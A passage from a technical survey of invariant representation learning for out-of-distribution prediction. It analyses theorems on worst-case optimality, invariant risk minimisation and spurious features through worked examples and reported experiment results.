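This amounts to keeping each label with its variables in S and randomly shuffling the values of the remaining variables across examples. For the animals, it means pasting each one onto a background drawn at random from the whole collection.

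In the new environment, X_N is independent of the pair (X_S, Y). This implies the controllability condition, but Koyama and Yamaguchi show that the converse does not hold, because controllability allows the rest of the input to depend on Φ. For example, a studio photographer might choose a dark backdrop for pale animals and a pale one for dark animals. The backdrop then depends on the animal's coat, so it is not independent of Φ. The studio still counts as a controlled environment because the backdrop gives no further information about the label once the coat is known.

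Shuffling also preserves the distribution of X_N. Controllability does not require this, and the proof works with or without it. In environment e2 of the two-feature example, X2 equals 1 with probability 0.564. Shuffling would keep that probability, whereas setting q to 0.5 would change it to 0.5.

Apart from a technical requirement about densities, the theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues takes the maximum over all distributions that share P(Y|X_S). The shuffled distribution is one of these, so they do not have to assume separately that the shuffled environment exists. Defining the environments this way makes the theorem easy to state, but the collection of environments then depends on the chosen subset.

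Kühne and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't determine which invariant subset to use, because each one is optimal for its own collection of environments. They also note that the collection may include changes that can never occur. With e1 and e3, for instance, the empty subset is invariant because half the labels are 1 in both. The theorem correctly implies that a constant forecast of 50%, with a risk of 1 bit, is optimal over all distributions in which half the labels are 1. But these include environments in which X1 is no more useful than a coin toss. If X1 is known to be reliable everywhere, guarding against those environments adds more than half a bit of unnecessary risk.

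### From one representation to a training problem

Both theorems take the invariant representation as given. Toyota and Fukumizu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, instead choose the representation and predictor together by minimising total training risk. They search over all continuous representations that are invariant across the training environments and all continuous predictors built on them. They prove that every solution is worst-case optimal over the collection of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, in which the relation between Y and one block of the input, X1, is fixed and everything else may vary.

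For squared loss, the theorem has four conditions:

- The continuous representations that are invariant across the training environments are the same ones that are invariant across the whole collection.
- The training environments together cover every possible value of X1.
- The representation has at least as many dimensions as X1, so that it can retain all of it.
- The distribution of Y given X1 has a continuous density.

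For log loss and a label with finitely many categories, the last condition is instead that every value of X1 must leave at least two labels possible.

The proof that E[Y|X1] is worst-case optimal is short and again uses an environment in which the rest of the input is independent of X1 and Y. The new step is to prove that any representation invariant over the whole collection is a function of X1. Suppose that a representation Φ also depends on the other block, X2, so that for some value of X1 it takes different values at X2 = a and X2 = b. The collection contains an environment in which X2 = a when the label is 1 and X2 = b otherwise, and another in which these are reversed. With X1 held at that value, the same value of Φ means that the label is certainly 1 in one environment and certainly not 1 in the other, so Φ is not invariant. In the two-feature example, the environments with q = 1 and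 q = 0 are such a pair.

This step requires that at least two labels remain possible. If the animal's shape determines the label, X2 cannot indicate the right label in one environment and the wrong one in another while the shape stays the same. Every representation that includes the shape is then invariant, as in the cat and dog example.

The first condition is by far the most demanding. Toyota and Fukumizu say that it does not hold in general and that nobody has yet found conditions that guarantee it for this collection.

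### When strong interventions are not enough

One might expect the controllability condition to hold whenever the environments can change a spurious feature without restriction. Kühne and colleagues give a counterexample. The label Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Environments may set X2 in any way they like, including as a function of Y. A second feature, X1, reports the label through a mechanism that no environment touches:

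- if X2 = 0, X1 equals Y;
- if X2 = 1, X1 equals Y with probability 1 − p, where p is below one half.

(X1 is here an effect of the label, unlike X1 in the beer example.)

X1 is like a gauge, and X2 is like a switch that makes the gauge slightly noisy. P(Y|X1) depends on how often the switch is on, so X1 alone is not invariant. X1 and X2 together are not invariant either, because the switch setting may be correlated with the label in a way that differs between environments. The only invariant subset is the empty one, which gives a constant forecast of 50% and a squared error of 0.25.

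A predictor that uses the gauge does much better. It forecasts the gauge's reading when the switch is off and gives that reading a probability of 1 − p when the switch is on. Its average squared error is zero with the switch off and p(1 − p) with it on, so it is at most p(1 − p) in every environment, or 0.09 when p = 0.1. This predictor is outside the invariance set, yet it beats the invariant one in every environment, even though the environments can change X2 in any way. No controlled counterpart exists because the gauge always carries some information about the label.

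The stable blanket excludes every effect of the label that an environment disturbs, along with everything downstream of those effects. Here it is empty. The gauge is a direct and reliable effect of the label, but it is excluded because it is downstream of the switch. Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket is worst-case optimal if two requirements hold. First, any direct effect of the label that is downstream of a disturbed effect must itself be open to disturbance. Second, each environment must have a counterpart in which pure noise replaces all the disturbed effects. The gauge violates the first requirement. They show that, for every causal graph that violates this requirement, some regression model with that graph has a better predictor than the stable blanket.

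Anyone who knows the causal graph can easily check the first requirement, but the graph does not show whether the second holds, because that depends on how much the environments may vary.

### Choosing which environments to guard against

The case where q is between 0.8 and 1 matches Koyama and Yamaguchi's example, where every animal is photographed in its natural habitat. A classifier for camera traps in one national park may fit this case. A classifier for pictures that people upload from anywhere is much closer to the case where q can take any value.

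Sometimes the people affected by a prediction can change the spurious feature themselves. Kühne and colleagues give the example of an insurer that uses the colour of a car to predict claims. Once drivers know this, they can choose another colour and pay less without having fewer accidents. Web page owners did something similar with the keywords tag, a hidden list of terms meant to describe a page, and Google eventually dropped the tag from its ranking algorithm. If people can easily change a feature without affecting the label, the feature may stop being predictive, so it makes sense to include environments where it is useless when assessing worst-case risk.

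Kühne and colleagues tested such a contest on a light tunnel, a real device with a controllable lamp and several light sensors. The predictor had to infer a binary label derived from one sensor. An opponent could then choose among up to 49 settings that interfered with two other sensors, to lower the average prediction. The opponent succeeded only against the predictor that used every variable, and that predictor had the largest error when the opponent had many settings to choose from. Once the opponent could choose among about five settings, the lowest error came from a method that averages over subsets of variables that pass an invariance test and predict well. In simulations with a linear model, the predictor that used every variable did well against weak interventions, but its error rose sharply as they became stronger.

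The yeast experiments of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues show the same dependence on the test environment. They predicted the activity of one gene from that of others, and tested each prediction on an experiment in which one of the predictor genes was deleted. In 39 cases the deleted gene was a cause of the target, and ordinary regression on the pooled data did well. In 269 cases it was strongly correlated with the target but not a cause, and regression on an estimated invariant subset made fewer severe errors than pooling. On a data set about schools, the invariant method did no better or worse than pooling, which they attribute to the schools being too similar.

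Protecting against the worst case does not have to raise the average error. In a linear model where a spurious variable equals γY plus noise, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that the invariant predictor also has the lower average error if γ varies around zero across environments. If γ varies around some other value, the invariant predictor has the lower average error only when the environments differ enough.

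### Total darkness

Adding environments helps the invariant predictor only up to a point. If one of them is total darkness, the invariance set may be empty.

One dark environment is not enough to cause this. Suppose 30% of the animals in it are cows and black pictures occur nowhere else. A representation can give black pictures their own value. This value occurs in only one environment, where the probability of a cow given that value is 0.3, so the representation is still invariant. The dark environment is also its own controlled counterpart, since a black picture contains no further information. But the worst-case risk is at least 0.881 bits, the entropy of a binary label with probability 0.3.

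When cows make up 30% of the animals in one dark environment and 60% in another, the invariance set is empty, as in the earlier example, so the theorem does not apply.

A worst-case optimal predictor still exists, but it is of little use. For a black picture, a forecast of even odds has a risk of 1 bit in both dark environments, and any other forecast has a higher risk in one of them. No predictor can therefore have a worst-case risk below 1 bit, however well it does in daylight. A predictor that identifies every animal in daylight and gives even odds on black pictures has the same worst-case risk as one that always gives even odds, so the criterion ranks them equally.

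Koyama and Yamaguchi avoid this by narrowing the goal to labeling pictures in which most of the animal's body is clearly visible. This excludes pictures taken in darkness but keeps those taken in the studio, which the theorem requires.

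## Does maximising mutual information select a worst-case optimal representation?

The controllability theorem starts from a representation that someone has already found. In a second theorem, Koyama and Yamaguchi turn to the search itself. The theorem has two premises:

- Some member of the invariance set satisfies the controllability condition.
- Every member of the invariance set is a function of one common member, Φ₀.

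If both premises hold, the member that has the most mutual information with the label gives a worst-case optimal prediction. The second premise is easy to overlook, and fairly ordinary examples violate it.

### The proof

Let Φc be the controllable member and Φ* any maximiser of mutual information. Let Rₑ(Φ) be the risk of the prediction E[Y|Φ] in environment e.

1. By the controllability theorem, no predictor has a lower worst-case risk than E[Y|Φc].
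2. Φc is a function of Φ₀, so E[Y|Φc] is one of the predictions that can be made from Φ₀. Since P(Y|Φ₀) is the same everywhere, E[Y|Φ₀] is the best of those predictions in every environment. Therefore Rₑ(Φ₀) ≤ Rₑ(Φc) for every e, and E[Y|Φ₀] is also worst-case optimal.
3. Under the second premise, every maximiser gives the same prediction as Φ₀, as the section on the maximal invariant predictor proved. So E[Y|Φ*] is worst-case optimal too. ∎

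Koyama and Yamaguchi take a different route. They pick an environment e′ in which nothing beyond Φc helps to predict the label, and derive

P(Y|Φ₀) = P(Y|Φ₀, e′) = P(Y|Φc, e′) = P(Y|Φc).

The outer equalities hold because both representations are invariant, and the middle one holds by the choice of e′. This shows that the two predictions agree, but not that the representations are equivalent.

Even this agreement covers only inputs that occur in e′. In the cow and camel example where 90% of photographs are blurred both in the field and in the studio, no background occurs in both places. The whole photograph therefore belongs to the invariance set and serves as Φ₀, while the animal's shape is the controllable member. Predictions from the whole photograph and from the shape differ in the field, where the background helps with blurred animals, but their worst-case losses are equal, so the theorem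 still holds despite this gap in its proof.

### Average information and worst-case loss

Mutual information is an average over environments, and worst-case risk is not. For a member Φ of the invariance set and log loss,

H(Y|Φ) = Σₑ P(e) Rₑ(Φ),

so the most informative member is the one with the lowest average loss. The second premise makes the averaging harmless, because Φ₀ then has the lowest loss of all members in every environment. Without it, one member can have the lowest average loss while another has the lowest worst-case loss.

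Suppose that half the patients in each of two hospitals have a disease. A quick test, X1, gives the right answer 90% of the time in both hospitals. A scan, X2, either identifies the disease with certainty or comes out blank.

- In hospital A, the scanner is broken and every scan is blank.
- In hospital B, 10% of scans are blank. For those patients, the quick test is right only half the time. For the others, it is right 17 times out of 18, which brings its overall accuracy to 90%.

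The quick test and the scan are each in the invariance set. The scan is in it because the probability of disease after a blank scan is 50% in both hospitals, and clear scans occur only in B. The pair is not in the set, because after a blank scan and a positive quick test the probability of disease is 90% in A and 50% in B. Any representation that determined both results would also be outside the set, so the second premise fails.

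The first premise holds because hospital A is a controlled counterpart of both hospitals for the quick test. The quick test is therefore worst-case optimal, with a loss of 0.469 bits in each hospital. The scan has a loss of 1 bit in A and 0.1 bits in B.

If the hospitals supply equal amounts of data, the scan's average loss is 0.55 bits, and maximising mutual information selects the quick test. If hospital B supplies three quarters of the data, the scan's average loss falls to 0.325 bits, and maximising mutual information selects the scan, even though its worst-case loss is 1 bit, no better than always giving even odds. The selection switches when hospital B's share of the data passes about 59%, although the hospitals themselves and the worst-case losses are unchanged.

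Koyama and Yamaguchi prove that a controllable representation is the most informative in its controlled environment, which here is hospital A. But maximising information in the pooled data weights hospital A only by its share of that data.

### Two readers whose errors are linked

The next example needs no unusual weighting. Two radiologists read the same X-rays, and their readings X1 and X2 each match a fair binary label 90% of the time in every environment. Only the relation between their mistakes changes:

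- In the first environment, their errors are independent. Both are right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time.
- In the second, their errors never coincide. Both are right 80% of the time, and each is wrong alone 10% of the time.
- In the third, one copies the other, so their errors are identical.

Each of the two readings alone is in the invariance set, because its accuracy never changes. The pair is not in the set, because when both readings are positive, the label is positive with probability 0.988 in the first environment and 1 in the second. The two readings tie for the maximum mutual information, at 0.531 bits, but they give opposite predictions whenever the radiologists disagree.

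The table gives the log loss in bits of three forecasts. The first uses one radiologist's reading, and the second averages the probabilities from the two single-reader forecasts. The third combines the two readings in the way that is best if their errors are independent, giving 0.988 or 0.012 when they agree and 0.5 when they disagree.

| Forecast | Independent errors | Errors never coincide | Identical errors |
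|---|---|---|---|
| One reading alone | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Average of the two forecasts | 0.336 | 0.322 | 0.469 |
| Both, fitted to independent errors | 0.258 | 0.214 | 0.652 |

With the first two environments, the combined forecast has a worst-case loss of 0.258 bits. No predictor can do better, because none has a lower loss in the first environment. Either maximal invariant predictor has a worst-case loss of 0.469 bits. Breaking the tie between them would not remove the problem. If the first radiologist were right 91% of the time, the maximiser would be unique but would still leave out the second radiologist's useful opinion.

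Both premises fail in this case. No environment makes the second reading useless, so neither reading is controllable, and no member of the set determines both readings.

The first premise holds again once the third environment is added. In that environment one radiologist copies the other, so the second reading adds nothing and the environment is a controlled counterpart of all three. Each reading alone is then worst-case optimal, with a loss of 0.469 bits, while the forecast that combines them is overconfident and has a loss of 0.652 bits. The second premise still fails, because the two readings have no common source in the set. The two premises together are therefore sufficient for worst-case optimality, but the second is not necessary.

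The average of the two forecasts is at least as good as either one in all three environments, although it is not in the invariance set. This is because log loss and squared loss are convex in the forecast, so the loss of the averaged forecast is never more than the average of the two losses. When several members of the invariance set tie in every environment but disagree about individual cases, averaging their forecasts is an easy safeguard, and choosing one arbitrarily has no advantage.

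### When the members have a common source

If the collection of environments is rich enough, the second premise need not be assumed. Under the assumptions of Toyota and Fukumizu, described in the previous section, every continuous invariant representation is a function of X1, one block of the input. X1 is invariant, so it serves as Φ₀. For log loss, their training problem is the same as maximising mutual information with equal weight on each training environment, so their theorem applies directly to the maximal invariant predictor.

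This theorem doesn't apply to the radiologists because the second one's accuracy is the same in every environment. A collection containing every distribution with the same P(Y|X1) would include environments in which the second radiologist is usually wrong. X2 would then no longer be in the invariance set, and X1 would have no competitor.

For subsets of variables, causal assumptions can serve the same purpose. Under Patel's two conditions on the environments, every invariant subset contains all the direct causes of the label and none of its effects, so combining two invariant subsets gives another one. The set of all variables that are not effects of the label therefore contains every other invariant subset and can be used as Φ₀. Once the direct causes are known, the other variables in this set add no information about the label, so every invariant subset gives the same prediction.

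Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket, which can also include undisturbed effects of the label, has the lowest risk in every environment among all predictors that avoid the disturbed effects and everything downstream of them. Earlier work had proved this only for average risk, and only among invariant subsets. The stronger result removes the difficulty with weights, since a subset that is best in every environment is also best under any weighted average of the environments' risks.

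To conclude that the stable blanket is the most informative invariant subset, they also assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the causal graph implies it. Without this assumption, a subset that contains a disturbed effect could still pass the invariance test by numerical coincidence. This happens in the radiologist example if the second radiologist sometimes looks at the first one's reading. The environment then changes how X2 is produced, yet X2 still matches the label 90% of the time. Although this is technically a coincidence of parameters, it is fairly plausible that equally skilled colleagues would sometimes copy each other.

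The light-tunnel experiment of Kühne and colleagues gives some practical support for preferring the more informative invariant subset. Published information about the device suggests a causal graph in which the stable blanket contains only the lamp's colour setting. A predictor based on that setting alone had a higher error in the reference environment than one that also used two light sensors. The larger subset was the only one to pass both their invariance test and their test of predictive accuracy. Kühne and colleagues suspect that background light affects all the sensors, which would make the suggested graph incomplete.

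The first premise is still necessary even with these results. They identify the best member of the invariance set, but a predictor outside the set may have a lower worst-case risk.

### Sufficiency

Liu and colleagues derive worst-case optimality differently in their work on heterogeneous risk minimisation. Their main assumption is that Y = f(Φ*) + ε for some invariant representation Φ*, where the noise ε is independent of the whole input. They call this property sufficiency, and conclude that Φ* is the maximal invariant predictor and that E[Y|Φ*] is worst-case optimal. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) makes the same assumptions and draws the same conclusions for inputs in which invariant and spurious features are mixed.

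Read literally, sufficiency means that no other feature ever helps predict Y once Φ* is known. E[Y|Φ*] then equals E[Y|X] in every environment, so it is the best predictor in each one, and the worst-case theorem follows immediately. But the assumption also removes most of the problem, because ordinary regression on the pooled data would find the same predictor for every input that occurs in training, given enough data and a sufficiently flexible model.

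One simulation by Liu and colleagues fits this reading. The label includes a product of three invariant features, and the environments differ in how data points are selected. A linear model relies on the spurious feature because it cannot represent this product, not because the spurious feature carries extra information.

Their other main simulation contradicts sufficiency. They generate the spurious features from the label:

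Ψ* = θY + noise.

Ψ* therefore depends partly on ε. The variance of ε, 0.3, is the lowest mean squared error that any predictor based on Φ* alone can achieve. In the part of the data where the noise in Ψ* is smallest (standard deviation 0.2), adding a single spurious feature with θ = 0.5 would reduce this minimum to about 0.10.

The reported results confirm that Ψ* helps prediction. With one spurious feature, a rival method, environment inference for invariant learning, had an error of 0.075 in the first training environment. If sufficiency held, the error could not be below 0.3, the limit for Φ* alone. The rival method's error rose to 1.884 in the last test environment. Heterogeneous risk minimisation had errors of 0.317 and 0.320 in the same two environments, close to the 0.3 limit.

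The Colored MNIST experiment in the kernel paper violates sufficiency too. A model trained in the ordinary way reached 84.5% accuracy on the training data, more than the 80% a perfect invariant model would reach, but only 10.6% in the test environment.

Their appendix also includes a proof that every maximal invariant predictor is sufficient, but the two-feature example with all three environments is a counterexample. X1 is the only member of the invariance set there, yet X2 also helps predict the label in each environment.

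### What heterogeneity adds

A weaker reading of independence saves the worst-case theorem. In this reading, ε is independent of Φ* only, so other features may carry information about ε. The proof by Liu and colleagues then needs their second assumption, heterogeneity, which states that P(Y|Ψ*) can change arbitrarily between environments. From any environment, they construct a controlled counterpart, like the shuffled environment of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, and they cite heterogeneity as the reason it exists.

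As worded, heterogeneity does not quite guarantee such an environment. It constrains P(Y|Ψ*), which describes the information Ψ* alone gives about Y, but the proof depends on the information Ψ* gives in combination with Φ*. Suppose Φ* is the result of a 90% accurate test and Ψ* records whether that result is correct. If both labels are equally likely and errors are equally common for each, Ψ* alone provides no information about the label, but Ψ* and Φ* together determine it. It would be safer to assume directly that the shuffled environment belongs to the collection.

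In the test environments of the anti-causal simulation, the noise in Ψ* has a standard deviation of 3 to 15. With one spurious feature and θ = 0.5, using Ψ* as well as Φ* could then lower the error from 0.3 to 0.298 at best, so these environments are almost controlled. Φ* alone has the same error in every environment, so one almost controlled environment is nearly enough to make it worst-case optimal. The simulation therefore supports the version of the theorem that assumes controllability.

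The weaker reading leaves one step unproved, namely that Φ* is the most informative member of the invariance set. Liu and colleagues prove this step using the independence of ε from the whole input. Without that independence, another member might be more informative, as the scan was in the hospital example. Toyota and Fukumizu's lemma rules this out, but only for a collection broad enough to include every distribution with the same P(Y|Φ*).

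### Stable predictors outside the invariance set

Some predictors use the same rule in every environment even though the label is not independent of the environment given their output. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, ask whether such a predictor should use all the stable information available to it. (The first author is Mingzhou Liu; the papers on heterogeneous risk minimisation are by Jiashuo Liu.)

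They divide the variables into stable ones, whose causal mechanisms never change, and mutable ones, whose mechanisms differ between environments. They then predict the label from

E[ Y | x_S, do(x_M) ],

where x_S are the stable variables and x_M the mutable ones. The notation do(x_M) means that one treats the mutable variables as if an experimenter had set them, so their values provide no evidence about whatever normally causes them. They still affect how one should interpret the stable variables. This prediction depends only on mechanisms that never change, which is why the rule is the same everywhere.

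Liu and colleagues prove that using the whole stable set is worst-case optimal among such predictors if every direct effect of the label that is downstream of a mutable direct effect is itself mutable. Kühne and colleagues later used the same graphical condition for the stable blanket. When it holds, the interventional prediction reduces to an ordinary conditional expectation, and the shuffling argument applies.

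When it fails, using all the stable information can be harmful. Liu and colleagues give a counterexample with three binary variables. Their printed parameters include two different values for the same probability, but the claim holds with simpler numbers. Suppose 10% of patients are ill. A test is right 90% of the time when its device works and is no better than a coin toss when the device is faulty. How faults depend on illness may differ between hospitals. The device's status is mutable, and the test result is stable.

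The predictor that uses the test forecasts a 10% chance of illness when the device is faulty. When the device works, it forecasts 50% after a positive result and 1.2% after a negative one. The alternative is to forecast 10% for everyone. Their squared errors are:

| Hospital | Uses the test | Always 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Device works for everyone | 0.055 | 0.090 |
| Device faulty for everyone | 0.090 | 0.090 |
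| Device faulty only for the ill | 0.104 | 0.090 |

In the last hospital, the test does not help identify the patients who are ill and produces false alarms among those who are not. Its worst-case error is 0.104, compared with 0.090 for the constant forecast.

The theorem of Koyama and Yamaguchi gives the right answer here. If hospitals may link faults to illness in any way, only a constant is invariant. It is also controllable, because the hospital where every device is faulty provides no information about the patients. So the constant is both the maximal invariant predictor and worst-case optimal.

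The gauge and switch example of Kühne and colleagues, described in the previous section, has the same causal graph, but in that example the predictor that uses the gauge beats the constant predictor in every environment. The graph alone therefore does not determine which predictor is better when the condition fails.

Liu and colleagues explain why earlier optimality proofs, which concern ordinary conditional expectations, don't cover these cases. The proofs work by altering the unstable variables without changing the joint distribution of the label and the chosen features, so the predictor's risk stays the same. This is impossible in the hospital example, because changing the device's status also changes how the test result relates to illness. The predictor that uses the test is the best one in a hospital where faults occur at random, but that does not limit its error in other hospitals.

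### Searching for the subset with the lowest worst-case risk

When the graphical condition fails, Liu and colleagues estimate the worst-case risk of each stable subset directly. They train a neural network to set the mutable variables, as a function of their causes, so that the predictor's error is as large as possible. They prove that such a fixed rule can reach the maximum if the mutable mechanisms can vary without restriction. They then select the subset with the lowest estimated worst-case risk.

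In a simulation where the condition held, this method and an earlier one that selects subsets by validation loss both had a largest error of 0.926. When the condition failed, this method had a small advantage, with a largest error of 1.079 against 1.101 for the earlier one. Invariant risk minimisation with the information bottleneck also had 1.079.

The difference was larger in a medical application. Liu and colleagues used data from 757 people in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a study that collects brain scans and clinical records. They predicted a score for difficulties with everyday activities, mainly from the volumes of brain regions, and treated seven age groups as environments. They trained on four groups and tested on the other three, in three random splits. The causal graph they estimated violated the condition, so they had to compare subsets. There were 2²⁵ (about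 34 million) subsets, but according to the graph, many must give identical predictions. Grouping these left 25,307 cases and cut the estimated computing time from 6.4 years to 42 hours.

| Method | Largest mean squared error across test groups |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction from all variables | 1.399 |
| Heterogeneous risk minimisation | 1.272 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 1.223 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 1.176 |
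| Stable subset chosen by validation loss | 1.069 |
| Stable subset chosen by estimated worst-case risk | 0.890 |

Subsets with a lower estimated worst-case risk tended to have a lower largest error in the test groups, while subsets with a lower validation loss tended to have a higher one. This is the most direct evidence here that average performance can be a poor guide to the worst case, though it comes from only three splits, and the smallest age group had 27 people. The method also depends on an estimated graph in which the questionnaire score has arrows to brain regions. Because a questionnaire score cannot cause brain regions to shrink, it has to stand in for the disease, and any errors in that substitution carry over into the estimated worst-case risk.

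## What the training environments can and cannot reveal

A learner can check the label condition only in the environments that supplied data. Write 𝓘(train) for the invariance set of those environments and 𝓘(all) for the set of every environment in which the predictor may have to work. Then

𝓘(all) ⊆ 𝓘(train).

This holds because a relation that is the same in every environment is also the same in the training environments.

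The reverse inclusion can fail, and maximising information then hurts the learner. On the training data, the best member of the larger set provides at least as many bits about the label as the best member of the smaller one. This advantage would persist on fresh data from the same environments, so ordinary validation cannot show that a feature will fail later.

### The cat and dog table

Liu and colleagues illustrate the gap with their photographs of cats and dogs. The table lists the background and the photographer's signature for each animal in four environments, here called A to D, and in two mixtures of them. The values in the last two columns hold if cats and dogs are equally common.

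| Environment | Cats | Dogs | P(cat given water) | P(cat given Irma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | water, Irma | grass, Eric | 1 | 1 |
| B | grass, Eric | water, Irma | 0 | 0 |
| C | water, Eric | grass, Irma | 1 | 0 |
| D | grass, Irma | water, Eric | 0 | 1 |
| M1 | 90% A, 10% B | 90% A, 10% B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| M2 | 90% C, 10% D | 90% C, 10% D | 0.9 | 0.1 |

As training environments, M1 and M2 reveal that the signature is not invariant, but they don't reveal this about the background, because water indicates a cat with probability 0.9 in both. If the mixtures are split into A, B, C and D, the probabilities for both features vary between 0 and 1, so both features fail the invariance test.

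Even then, every representation that includes the animal feature passes, because that feature equals the label in this example. Adding noise fixes this. Suppose some pictures are blurred, so that the animal's shape matches the label only 90% of the time, while background and signature still follow the label as in the table, independently of the blur.

With M1 and M2, shape and background behave like the pair (X1, X2) at q = 0.9. Together they pass the invariance test and leave 0.258 bits of uncertainty about the label, compared with 0.469 bits for shape alone, so the maximal invariant predictor for the training environments uses the background. In B and D, where the background always indicates the wrong animal, the predictor's log loss is 1.54 bits.

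After the split, a cat shape on water has probability 1 of being a cat in A and 0 in B, so neither the pair nor the whole photograph is invariant. The shape alone is invariant. With equal weights on the four environments, no other member of the invariant set is more informative about the label, because background and signature together give no information about it in the pooled data.

### What a new environment can change

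As the counterexample to Liu and colleagues' theorem showed, a new environment can remove representations from the set even if it preserves P(Y|Φ̂) for the current maximiser Φ̂. Φ̂ stays in the set, and the set can only shrink, so Φ̂ remains the most informative member if information is measured on the old data. If the new data are included in the average, Φ̂ may no longer be the most informative. In the earlier hospital example, the quick test beat the scan when hospitals A and B had equal weight. If a third hospital identical to B is added and all three have equal weight, the scan's average loss falls from 0.55 to 0.40 bits while the quick test's stays at 0.469. The maximiser changes although the set does not. Such a change cannot happen if every member of the set is a function of Φ̂.

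An environment where a predictor's stated probabilities are correct cannot remove that predictor from the set. Someone collecting more data to correct a predictor should therefore look for environments where its stated probabilities are wrong.

### Spurious features that cancel out

A few environments may fail to expose a large number of spurious features, even if every one of those features changes between environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study this in a simple model in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. The label is 1 or −1 with fixed frequencies. Given the label, the invariant features are normally distributed with the same means and variance in every environment. The dₛ spurious features are also normally distributed, but their means and variance depend on the environment. The learner receives an invertible linear mixture of all these features, with unlimited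 data from each environment.

Two spurious features can each have variance 1 and, for label 1, means of 3 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 3 in the second. For label −1, the signs are reversed. Each feature's relation to the label changes between environments, but for label 1 their sum s has mean 4 and variance 2 in both. If the labels are equally common, the log-odds of label 1 given s are 4s in both environments, so s belongs to the invariance set for these two environments. In a third environment where the means for label 1 are −3 and −1, the log-odds are −4s.

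In general, such a combination needs a direction p and a constant c with

p · μₑ = c σₑ²

in every training environment, where μₑ holds the spurious means and σₑ² is their variance. Each environment contributes one equation, and there are dₛ + 1 unknowns. A non-zero solution therefore always exists with dₛ environments or fewer, and with more than dₛ it exists only by coincidence. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, for linear representations, the solution of invariant risk minimisation uses only invariant features exactly when there are more than dₛ environments, under mild conditions that exclude coincidences. With fewer, the solution that includes a falsely invariant combination has a strictly lower training risk. Some solutions even use spurious features alone and still beat the invariant predictor in training.

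Such features have several names. Li, Shen and colleagues, in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, call them pseudo-invariant and give the example of fur colour when every bear in the training environments is black. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Fake OOD Invariance*, use the term fake invariance for a feature that passes the label condition together with the true invariant features but fails it alone. X2 fits this description with e1 and e2. The sum s does not, because it also passes alone. The difference is that their argument assumes label frequencies vary between environments, whereas in the Gaussian model they are fixed.

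### Getting by with fewer environments

Photographs may have thousands of spurious dimensions, so requiring dₛ + 1 environments is impractical for them. Later work lowers the number by using more of the model's structure.

Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, look directly for the directions in which the data vary between environments. Among cases with label 1, the mean input varies only along spurious directions. Each additional environment reveals at most one new direction, so a method based on means needs dₛ + 1 environments to find all dₛ of them. With k classes, each class has its own mean, so about dₛ/k + 1 environments are enough.

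Covariances reveal much more. Write the input as A times the invariant features plus B times the spurious ones. Within a class, its covariance in environment e is

σ_c² AAᵀ + σₑ² BBᵀ,

where σ_c² is the variance of the invariant features. Subtracting the covariances of two environments cancels the first term and leaves a multiple of BBᵀ. Any direction in which this difference is zero is free of spurious features. Two environments are therefore enough for any number of spurious features, provided that σₑ² differs between them.

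This depends on the particular form of the covariance. In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) allow the spurious covariance to be any matrix plus random noise that differs between environments. In each round, their algorithm takes a new group of environments and keeps the largest set of feature combinations whose second moments, given the label, agree within that group. A spurious combination that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next, and the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of dₛ. Under the same assumptions, ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation can still fail with dₛ environments.

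Both approaches assume that the invariant features have the same distribution given the label in every environment. In the two-feature example, this class-conditional matching would keep X2 and exclude X1 when applied to e1 and e2.

Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features*, try to filter out falsely invariant features without collecting more environments. They suppose that the learned feature is a mixture

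Z = a·Z_inv + b·Z_sp,

where Z_inv is truly invariant and Z_sp only appears to be. The two are independent given the label, and all three variables have variance 1 given the label, which forces a² + b² = 1. A standard inequality then gives

H(Z|Y) ≥ a² H(Z_inv|Y) + b² H(Z_sp|Y).

If H(Z_inv|Y) is the smaller of the two entropies, H(Z|Y) is lowest when b = 0, so penalising it removes the spurious part.

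The conclusion depends on that last assumption. If the spurious feature has the lower entropy given the label, then by the same proof the penalty removes the invariant part. In the pooled training data of Colored MNIST, the spurious feature, colour, does have the lower entropy given the label, at 0.61 bits against 0.81 for the digit class. On one version of that data set, the method of Nguyen and colleagues reached 17.5% accuracy, about the same as ordinary training. On another version, where each of the ten digits has its own colour and the label is the digit, it reached 85.7%, against 61.5% for invariant risk minimisation.

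Their tests also show that the number of environments can matter a lot. On one linear benchmark, invariant risk minimisation averaged 86% accuracy with six environments and 51% with three, and no method exceeded 52% with three. The results with six environments varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 17 to 20 points across methods.

### When two environments are enough

Counting dimensions gives no answer for the two-feature example, where the inputs take only four values. Kamath and colleagues consider a family of environments in which the labels are equally common and only the reliability q of X2 varies. Any two environments with different values of q are enough to identify every predictor that is invariant over the whole family.

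This extends to other families in which a parameter θ determines the environment, but continuous change in the probabilities with θ is not enough. Suppose that P(X1 = 1) varies with θ throughout, but q stays at 0.9 until θ reaches ¼ and then falls. Even training on all of the infinitely many environments with θ below ¼ would leave the pair (X1, X2) in the invariance set.

If there are finitely many inputs and labels, and every probability is an analytic function of θ, meaning that a power series describes it near each point, then almost any two environments identify the whole invariance set. An analytic function that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere, so a relation that is constant over an interval of θ covered in training cannot vary outside it.

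"Almost" excludes pairs that agree by coincidence. If the usefulness of a background depends on the length of the day, comparing a spring date with an autumn date that has equal daylight does not reveal this dependence. The pair e1 and e2 is another exception in the family where both P(X1 = 1) and q can vary, because q is 0.9 in both. Such pairs may be quite common in practice, since many differences between two hospitals or countries have no effect on a given spurious feature.

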